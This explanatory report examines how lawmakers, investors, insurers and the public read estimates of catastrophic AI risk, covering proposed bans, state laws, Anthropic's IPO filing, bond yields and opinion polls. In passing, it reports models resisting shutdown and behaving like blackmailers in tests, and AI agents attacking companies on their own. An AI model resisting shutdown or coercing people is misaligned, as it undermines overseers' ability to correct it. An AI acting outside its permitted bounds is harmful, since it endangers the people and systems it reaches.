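After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison fits how they read the odds, because they want the law to treat superintelligence as too dangerous to own, whatever the chance that a particular owner would misuse it.

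### The cost of losing the lead

The Trump administration focuses first on the downsides of restraining AI. The Standard reports that the president's Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, though it includes measures against national security risks. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

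A defender of this policy can reasonably argue that an extinction estimate is an opinion, and that many of those who offer one have money or reputation riding on it. The losses from a ban would be real and immediate. Above all, American law has limited reach. If a Chinese company built the same system a year later, the United States would have given up its lead, and the world would face much the same risk with less American influence over it. In the inequality above, d would then be close to zero, so even someone who believes the risk is 20% might reject the ban.

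This is the developers' argument for building anyway, applied to countries instead of companies, and it also depends on a forecast. Nobody can be sure that China would keep building alone if the United States proposed that both countries stop. To address this risk, Sanders and Casar's bill would commit the government to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. How well that would work is equally uncertain. The argument is strongest when the race is close, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to be more careful.

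Doubting the motives of people who warn about AI doesn't help much in this debate. The Los Angeles Times notes that Trump's resistance to oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk, who were asking for limits on their own industry. One could reply that rules favor large companies, which cope with them more easily than newcomers do. But if the heads of AI companies are too self-interested to be believed about the danger, it's odd for the administration to trust them to police it.

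### The White House accord

Yet that is roughly what Trump did on 29 September 2026, when he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that Trump himself characterised the approach as "self-policing". Each company agreed to four layers of control:

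- It monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, within limits, how it is tested. The reports go to the company's board, so a bad result need not reach the government or the public.

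The case for the accord is that companies have their own reasons to keep it. A model that hacks a stranger's computer is bad for business, and the signatories linked safety to customers' trust. That reasoning is persuasive for harms that a company would pay for, but weaker for a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't pay or wouldn't exist to be sued. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord added less for them than it may have for the other signatories.

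The accord's signatories did agree that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The administration has also reacted to specific dangers before. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine new models before release, apparently because of their cyber risks. In October, he created a "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or around the beginning of February 2027.

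On the day of the accord, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. In Washington, the term can now mean either the software that answers questions on a government website or the technology Sanders wants to outlaw.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Sanders is willing to risk an unnecessary ban, while Trump is willing to risk acting too late. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for good evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm arrives, and a sudden jump in AI abilities could make it too late to act.

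For many technologies, it is sensible for regulators to wait and learn from the first accidents, because those are usually small compared with the benefits. With AI, nobody knows whether the small accidents will come first. That summer's attacks by AI agents were encouraging in one respect, because they served as a warning without killing anyone, but the next failure may not do the same.

Legislators can ease the dilemma by passing measures that are worth having even if the fears prove wrong, and that produce evidence in the meantime. A duty to report incidents is a small burden compared with a halt to development, and if the reports show nothing alarming, little is lost beyond the time spent on paperwork. If the reports get worse, legislators have a reason to act that doesn't depend on anybody's P(doom). The experts also describe arrangements in which a new sign of danger triggers a safeguard,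 or a developer has to present evidence of safety before release.

People who favour a ban can object that disclosing a risk doesn't remove it. Anthropic's current policy lets the company admit that a model poses a significant danger and release it anyway. Disclosure helps only if somebody reads the reports, understands them and has the power to intervene before the harm occurs. So far, the laws do more to produce reports than to give anyone that power.

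### How a law can do without a probability

Nobody can yet reliably measure the probability of catastrophe, so a legislature that wanted to cap it would have the same problem as a developer. Lawmakers instead define a harmful event and give developers duties connected with it, such as publishing a safety plan, following it and reporting incidents on time. A court can rule on whether a company met these duties without deciding whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%.

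California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

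New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, went further and forbade developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, lawmakers dropped that prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, has no minimum number of deaths and names four systemic risks that developers must always assess. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

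| Rule | Harm or system it covers | Main duty | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | None set |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Do not release a model with an "unreasonable risk" of such harm | None set |
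| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | None set |
| EU code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Assess each risk and decide by stated criteria whether it is acceptable | Left to the developer |
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that surpasses people in most domains or could disempower humanity | Do not build it | None set |

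None of these rules sets a number for acceptable risk. The EU code comes closest. Under it, developers are to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm and state in advance what level of risk they will accept, but the estimate can be in words, and the developer proposes the level. The other rules use terms such as "material" and "unreasonable" instead of a number.

Judges are used to such words. Under a well-known test in American negligence law, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is close to the inequality in the case for a ban, and New York's original wording might have brought it into AI cases. Judges can apply the test loosely when they roughly know the probability from similar accidents. Without such accidents, two honest judges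 could disagree about the probability as widely as Hinton and LeCun do. Dropping the prohibition spared New York's courts that problem, but removed the only part of the act that would have stopped a dangerous release outright.

Another drawback of the flexible wording is that two companies can comply with California's law while tolerating very different risks, as long as each follows the framework it publishes. Readers can see the difference, but the law doesn't settle which company is right.

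The thresholds also explain how a legislator can vote for these laws without accepting any estimate of P(doom). Fifty deaths is about the size of the event that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance of happening by 2050. The match isn't exact, because California's damage threshold is a hundred times lower than the panel's and its law covers only certain routes to harm. But the laws start at harms that many experts expect, and they cover extinction only because it would kill more than 50 people. Fines would be pointless after an extinction, so only the duties that apply beforehand could help.

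Warnings of catastrophe appear in some bills, usually to justify the rules rather than as part of them. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a halt to the building of data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) begins its findings with experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". Findings explain why Congress is acting but impose no obligations, so a sponsor can include an alarming estimate there without having to defend it in court.

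### What local officials thought

Politicians who give speeches about extinction may not be typical. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%.

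Most of the increase was among Republicans, whose support rose from 43% to 68%, while support among Democrats rose from 75% to 84%. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Officials also became more pessimistic about the long run. In 2022 they were almost evenly divided on whether AI's overall impact up to 2100 would be good or bad. In 2023, 55% expected it to be negative and 22% positive. Support and pessimism rose together, but the survey can't show that one caused the other, and Hatz and colleagues avoid attributing the changes entirely to ChatGPT.

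Many officials evidently wanted regulation without feeling able to judge the technology, so the 74% doesn't show that they accepted catastrophic estimates. The effects that officials most often expected were more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%). About a quarter said they didn't know whether AI would change the probability of a war between great powers. And 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, against 30% who felt adequately informed. Wanting regulation anyway is reasonable, because people who don't know the odds have a particular interest in making the companies reveal what they know.

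Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most risks and benefits, but differed more on what to do about them. Democrats were more supportive of many measures, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. If that pattern holds for catastrophic risk, the parties would still disagree about much of the policy even if they agreed on the probability.

The survey is dated. Its second wave took place when GPT-4 was a few months old, before California or New York had passed their laws and long before AI agents were attacking companies on their own. It also included no state or federal legislators. Hatz and colleagues point out that local officials still matter because their rules can spread to higher levels of government, as Seattle's AI guidelines spread into Washington state law. But members of Congress have staff, lobbyists and party leaders to advise them,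 and may read an estimate differently from a town councillor.

### Congress after the midterms

*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders's bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. (His declaration was a speech and changed no law, because only a president can formally declare a national emergency.) But Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. He will probably chair the Senate's health and labour committee. His bill didn't go to that committee, but as chair he could hold hearings and call company heads as witnesses.

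Support for a ban is growing on the left of the Democratic Party. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants it on the party's agenda "on day 1", and Curi reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggests that even if the effort fails, Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy.

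Other members of Congress, including some Republicans, have proposed less drastic measures. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems. Companies that don't comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). On the day Sanders announced his ban, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams notes that it would only have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents.

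A discussion draft from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, comes closest to addressing the question that the state laws leave open. Its *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that the draft defines. The phrase applies "acceptable" to the safeguards rather than to the remaining risk. An inspector can check safeguards, but to judge the remaining risk she would need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which lawmakers have so far done without.

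A law requiring testing or audits could attract votes from both parties. A ban would be much harder to pass. Under the Senate's usual rules, it would need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and if Trump vetoed it, two-thirds of both chambers would have to vote to override him.

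## How investors and insurers read the odds

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), in which it warned that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About three weeks later investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, in one of the largest IPOs ever.

The buyers may still have taken the warning seriously. An investor can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still buy, because no other investment would pay out after extinction either. But he does have to consider the damage AI could do to the company short of extinction. Insurers have to price that kind of damage, which many are reluctant to do.

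### A warning without a number

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks when it listed in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length of Anthropic's section is a poor guide to how much the company worries about extinction, because the section also covers risks such as slowing growth, hackers and the loss of key staff, and its passage on extinction is short.

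Anthropic also words the warning in its prospectus carefully. It writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about what advanced AI could do without appropriate safeguards, particularly if someone misused it or let it act with great autonomy. The sentence, reprinted in full in DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), begins "Concerns have been raised", so Anthropic never quite states the danger as its own opinion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains about this grammar and thinks the company played down the danger to sound as normal as possible. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic admits there is "no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

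Press accounts of Anthropic's S-1 filing cite no probability of catastrophe from it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives a range of 10–25%, but this is chief executive Dario Amodei's own P(doom), so investors who wanted odds had to get them from his interviews.

### What a risk factor is for

A risk factor is a statement in a share prospectus of something that could harm the company or its investors. US rules require a company to describe the material ones, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. If the company leaves out a material fact it should have disclosed, buyers can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 without having to prove that it meant to deceive them.

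The warning therefore also gives Anthropic a legal defence, because a shareholder who loses money after an AI disaster will find it hard to claim that the company hid the danger. Courts give more weight to specific warnings than to boilerplate, which encourages lawyers to be thorough. Lawyers also have good reason to include too much, since an unnecessary paragraph costs almost nothing compared with the billions that an omitted risk can cost.

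The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of what its managers believe, because a company that feared extinction would have to mention the risk, and a company that thought the fear absurd might still mention it on its lawyers' advice. Anthropic is legally liable for what the prospectus says, and The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that this makes it more significant than the company's earlier warnings, which were easy to make and helped the brand. But companies mostly face liability for understating a risk, not for overstating it. Better evidence of sincerity is that Amodei and his colleagues had been saying much the same for years when no securities law required it.

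A risk factor gives a company less legal protection if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Press accounts differ on how Anthropic's filing handled this, and the answer might matter a good deal in court. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes resistance to shutdown and "behaviour resembling blackmail" as concerns about future systems, while DMNews reports that the company says its models have already shown such behaviour in tests.

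### What the buyers made of it

Anthropic had expected to sell its IPO shares at $70 to $78. On 18 November it set the price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Morningstar valued the shares at $92 each and Melius Research set a two-year target of $155. An analyst could move from $92 to $155 by changing the growth forecast, without changing the estimated chance of extinction.

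The investors quoted in the press mostly talked about money. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors, who expected the company to "garner a large slice of the opportunity". According to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*, Eshaan Lazarus, founder of the trading firm 021 Trade, raised the possibility that Anthropic "may wipe out the human race", but his interest as an investor was in whether the share sale would show that the AI boom was ending.

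Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research came closest to explaining how the danger matters to a shareholder. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, he says the more immediate issue is what "model misbehavior" means for Anthropic's ability to grow. He presumably means that a model that breaks into other people's computers is hard to sell, and may prompt regulators to act against the company long before it threatens humanity.

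Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought AI companies' calls for caution were meant to win over investors and could help the largest companies keep out smaller rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Senator Elizabeth Warren accepted that the danger was real and wanted more scrutiny before people's retirement savings became tied to it. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety. He also said that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable.

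### Why extinction drops out of the price

Suppose an investor is choosing between a share and a bond. If humanity survives the next ten years, she expects the share to be worth S and the bond B. If it doesn't, both are worth nothing to her. With a probability p of extinction, the expected values are

(1 − p) × S and (1 − p) × B.

An investor comparing a share with a bond can ignore the probability of extinction, p, if both would be worthless afterwards, because it multiplies both expected values by the same factor, (1 − p). If the share would otherwise be worth $200 and the bond $150, a 10% chance of extinction lowers their expected values to $180 and $135, and the share is still worth a third more. Mowshowitz writes that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically", in a comparison of Anthropic's shares with its debt, which has a credit rating just below investment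 grade.

A person with a high P(doom) may even want Anthropic shares more. She probably expects very rapid AI progress. Experts on the LEAP panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe about five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If she does expect rapid progress, she should also expect Anthropic to make very large profits in the worlds where humanity survives. A high share price therefore mostly shows that buyers expect AI to be profitable if things go well, not that they think it is safe.

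The calculation leaves out whether buying the share makes extinction more likely, and buyers have no financial reason to settle that question before placing an order. One small investor can tell herself that her purchase makes no difference because somebody else would have bought the share. Together, the buyers gave Anthropic about $79 billion, which will pay for a lot of computing power. Whether that raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the argument about careful developers, which Anthropic's own staff also rely on, is right.

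### The losses that do count

In its filing, Anthropic describes many ways investors could lose money short of human extinction. Another company's model could cause a disaster, leading to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would affect the whole industry. Courts could hold Anthropic liable for what its models do. Moran mentions that a coalition of advocacy groups has already sued the company and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic might also discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

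A halt to releases could be especially costly. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive its customers' usage and so its revenue, while much of its spending is fixed in advance. The Tech Portal reports commitments of about $895 billion for purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. At the end of September the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a bad year even without the money from the IPO, but several years of flat revenue would be harder to withstand.

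Anthropic might also choose to hold a model back. As a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount. Shareholders who disliked a delay could do little about it, because the founders control 50.1% of the general vote and a trust without a financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors should expect some lost revenue if they believe Amodei, who promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise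 on AI safety after record IPO* reports.

In September, traders showed that they respond more readily to lost revenue than to danger. After Amodei called for a slower pace of development, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $600 billion in market value in two days. Hindustan Times attributes the fall to worries that slower development would mean less spending on chips. Prices recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that they did not plan to invest less, and as enthusiasm for a new Meta product drew traders back. A promise to keep spending would probably not have reassured traders who were mainly worried about extinction.

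Shareholders have reason to count even survivable losses only up to the value of their shares, because they can lose no more than that. Suppose an AI disaster does $10 trillion of damage and ruins a company worth $1.5 trillion. The shareholders lose $1.5 trillion, and the remaining $8.5 trillion falls on the victims, their insurers and taxpayers. If the yearly chance of this is 1%, the expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the shareholders' part is only $15 billion. A share price can therefore be reasonable for the buyer and still leave out most of the expected harm.

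### Looking for extinction in interest rates

The risk of extinction affects an investor's decision whether to invest at all, though not her choice between two assets. Savings are useless to people who don't live to spend them, so a person who fears extinction should want to save less, and a borrower would have to offer her more interest to persuade her to lend.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish turned this into a test, first in a 2023 essay and then in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In a standard economic model,

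r = ρ + h + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ is time preference, which is how much people prefer having things sooner even without any danger. The extinction hazard h is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption. Risk aversion is γ, which in this model also measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

Growth raises the rate because people who expect to be much richer in ten years see little reason to save now. The test is attractive because transformative AI should push rates up whether it goes well or badly. It raises g if it makes everyone rich and h if it threatens to kill everyone.

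With a time preference of 1%, a risk aversion of 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 1% + 2%, or 3%. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, or about 1.05% a year if the danger is constant, would raise the rate to about 4.05%. A risk as high as Evan Hubinger's estimate therefore adds about one percentage point. An AI boom that raised growth to 10% a year would add eight points.

One percentage point is a lot in the bond market, where traders notice changes of a few hundredths of a point. But the extra point applies only during the dangerous decade. The yield on a 30-year bond roughly reflects the average of the rates expected over its life, so if the danger passed after ten years, the extra yield would shrink to about a third of a point. A lower estimate, such as the LEAP experts' 10% by 2100, which assumes rapid progress, averages 0.14 percentage points a year, too little to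 distinguish from ordinary movements in bond yields.

In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term real interest rates that investors as a whole did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within the next few decades. Low rates are better evidence against expectations of explosive growth than against a moderate fear of extinction, because expectations of explosive growth could raise rates much more.

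### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many other things, including central banks, government deficits and an ageing population that saves for retirement. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to avoid this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by studying how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release made investors expect faster growth or more danger, long-term yields should have risen.

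Bond yields fell after AI model releases, by both the average and the median response, and moved most for bonds with long maturities. Yields on government, inflation-protected and corporate bonds all stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi call the changes economically large and statistically significant. In their model, the falls mean that investors expected less growth after a release, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or an economy of near-limitless plenty were less likely. Changes in uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the result.

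Suppose, for illustration, that the release of a more capable chatbot lowered long-term real yields by 0.1 percentage points, and that the whole fall came from a change in investors' fear of extinction. Investors would then have cut their estimate of the yearly extinction risk by 0.1 points, or about one percentage point over a decade. It is hard to believe that the release reassured them that much. A cut of 0.1 points in expected growth, with a risk aversion of 1, would lower yields by the same amount, and yields alone cannot show which of the two happened.

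Investors also react only to surprises. If they expected an even better model, a release could disappoint them and lower yields even though AI had clearly advanced. There were few major releases in the two years studied, and yield changes over several weeks also reflect much other economic news. The period also ended before AI agents had attacked anyone on their own. So the study is decent evidence that these releases did not frighten bondholders, but it doesn't measure their P(doom).

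A more basic problem is that the formula covers only extinction, where savings become worthless. In a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, most people would survive, many of them much poorer and in need of their savings. Someone who fears that kind of disaster has reason to save more and to buy safe government bonds, which pushes yields down. Growing fear of AI could therefore raise or lower interest rates, depending on whether people imagine extinction or a catastrophe that most would survive.

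People with a high P(doom) have only a weak financial reason to move market prices towards their own estimate. A trader who expects interest rates to rise can sell borrowed long-term bonds and buy them back when they are cheaper, but she makes money only if other traders come to share her view while there is still time to spend it. If they never do, she pays the costs of the bet for years before dying in the catastrophe. She could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but few lenders will fund such a plan, and she would regret it if she turned out to be wrong. Low rates suggest that most of the money in the bond market belongs to people who are not planning for the end of the world, but they may never have thought about it.

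### Why insurers step back

Insurers face a worse trade-off than shareholders. A shareholder can lose what he paid and may gain many times as much, whereas an insurer collects a fixed premium and may have to pay out many times that amount. Extinction would leave neither of them with anything to settle, so the worst case for an insurer is a disaster that people survive and that produces claims everywhere.

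In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities connected with AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion covered claims over almost any use of AI by the customer. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusions. From January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, also offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for injury and damage.

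This doesn't mean that insurers have a high P(doom). The claims they had seen were mundane. Air Canada, for instance, had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Many older policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may be covering a risk it never charged for. If it excludes AI, it can sell that cover separately and set the price and limit.

Insurers worry most that many customers may rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. If the claims are independent, it should expect about 100 of them and will rarely see more than 130, so $130 million is normally enough. If instead all the customers use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it fails everywhere at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But in the bad year the insurer owes $10 billion, about 77 times the $130 million that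 was enough before. It would have to keep that much in reserve, and charging customers for this would make the policies very expensive.

An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single failure that caused thousands of losses at the same time. According to the same report, Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents.

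The median expert in the LEAP forecasts gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050, or about 4% a year. If every such event cost $100 billion, the panel's threshold for damage, insurers would need $4 billion a year in premiums to cover the average loss. Many of these events would cost less, since 50 deaths are also enough to qualify. Insurers could probably collect $4 billion a year from an industry of this size, but it would be much harder to pay for a $100 billion loss in the second year, when they would have collected only $8 billion.

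The cover AI companies can buy seems small by comparison. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage threshold for a catastrophe under California's law, and 0.3% of the $100 billion in the LEAP question.

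A year later Anthropic told investors that the market for AI insurance was still developing and that it might not find cover for some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. It added that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", had the capacity to cover. CBS News quotes a fuller version, in which Anthropic also doubts the industry's expertise. More capital would solve the capacity problem, but expertise is harder to acquire because insurers normally learn what to charge from past losses, and there have been no losses from an AI catastrophe.

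Governments have stepped in before when insurers would not cover the worst case. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers covered the first $60 million of damage from an American nuclear accident, the government added up to $500 million, and the operator owed nothing beyond that. Power companies could then build reactors without risking ruin. A similar arrangement for AI would make insurance easier to get, but taxpayers would carry much of the risk, and developers would have less reason to worry about how large it is.

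## How the public reads the odds

A catastrophe would harm people who never bought Anthropic's shares or used its models. Most of them see estimates of the risk in news reports, which often omit the event an estimate refers to and the period it covers. The main evidence of how they interpret the odds comes from opinion polls, in which a great many people say that AI could end humanity.

The share of people who say AI could end humanity depends heavily on the question. In September 2026, while warnings from people at Anthropic were in the news, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together, these groups make up the 63% in the Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

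Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Figures were lower when polls asked stricter questions, such as whether extinction was likely. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) found that 27% of registered voters thought extinction because of AI was likely. In an earlier poll by Yahoo and the polling firm YouGov, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

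| Poll of Americans | Date and respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | AI likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
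| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026, adults | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

### What the answers can show

None of these figures is a P(doom), because Public First's answer options were words rather than numbers, and people attach different probabilities to the same word. One person may call a 2% risk "moderate" because everyone's life is at stake, while another may use the word only for a 30% risk. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same poll, rightly warns that the answers express public fears, not a scientific estimate of the probability.

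Concern is an even looser measure. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has good reason to be somewhat concerned, so Quinnipiac could have found 73% of people concerned even if nobody in the sample put the risk above 1%.

Even "almost certainly," which sounds more definite, may not reflect a firm belief. Seventeen percent of American adults is about 45 million people, and far fewer seem to live as though the end were near. Respondents can agree with a worry in a poll without having to give up a product, pay a tax or defend the answer a year later. Some probably chose the most alarming answer to show how much they dislike AI.

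Changes over time are hard to read for similar reasons. In May 2023, 54% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would threaten humanity and 31% that it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). People in 2023 were choosing between a threat and a benefit, while people in 2026 were rating their concern, so the 19-point difference between the 54% and the 73% of 2026 is not reliable evidence of a rise.

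In 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. AI is a technology, so the share concerned about AI in particular should be no higher. Yet YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI. The surveys ran at different times, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that the word "AI" brings a particular story to mind, while "a technology" doesn't.

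AI also worries people less than some other dangers do. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In Britain, only 5% picked robots or AI in 2016, but YouGov (2023) found that the share had risen by ten points after ChatGPT became famous.

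Members of the public on the LEAP panel put the chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35%, compared with the experts' 62%, so the public does not always rate AI risks higher than experts do. People who know how much critical infrastructure depends on software can probably imagine many ways AI could cause fifty deaths, whereas extinction by AI is a familiar story from films.

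### Slow down or stop

Support for a halt depends on the alternatives a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% chose the view that AI is already good enough, so development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% chose the view that development should continue because of AI's benefits. Someone content with today's chatbots could choose the pause without fearing extinction.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

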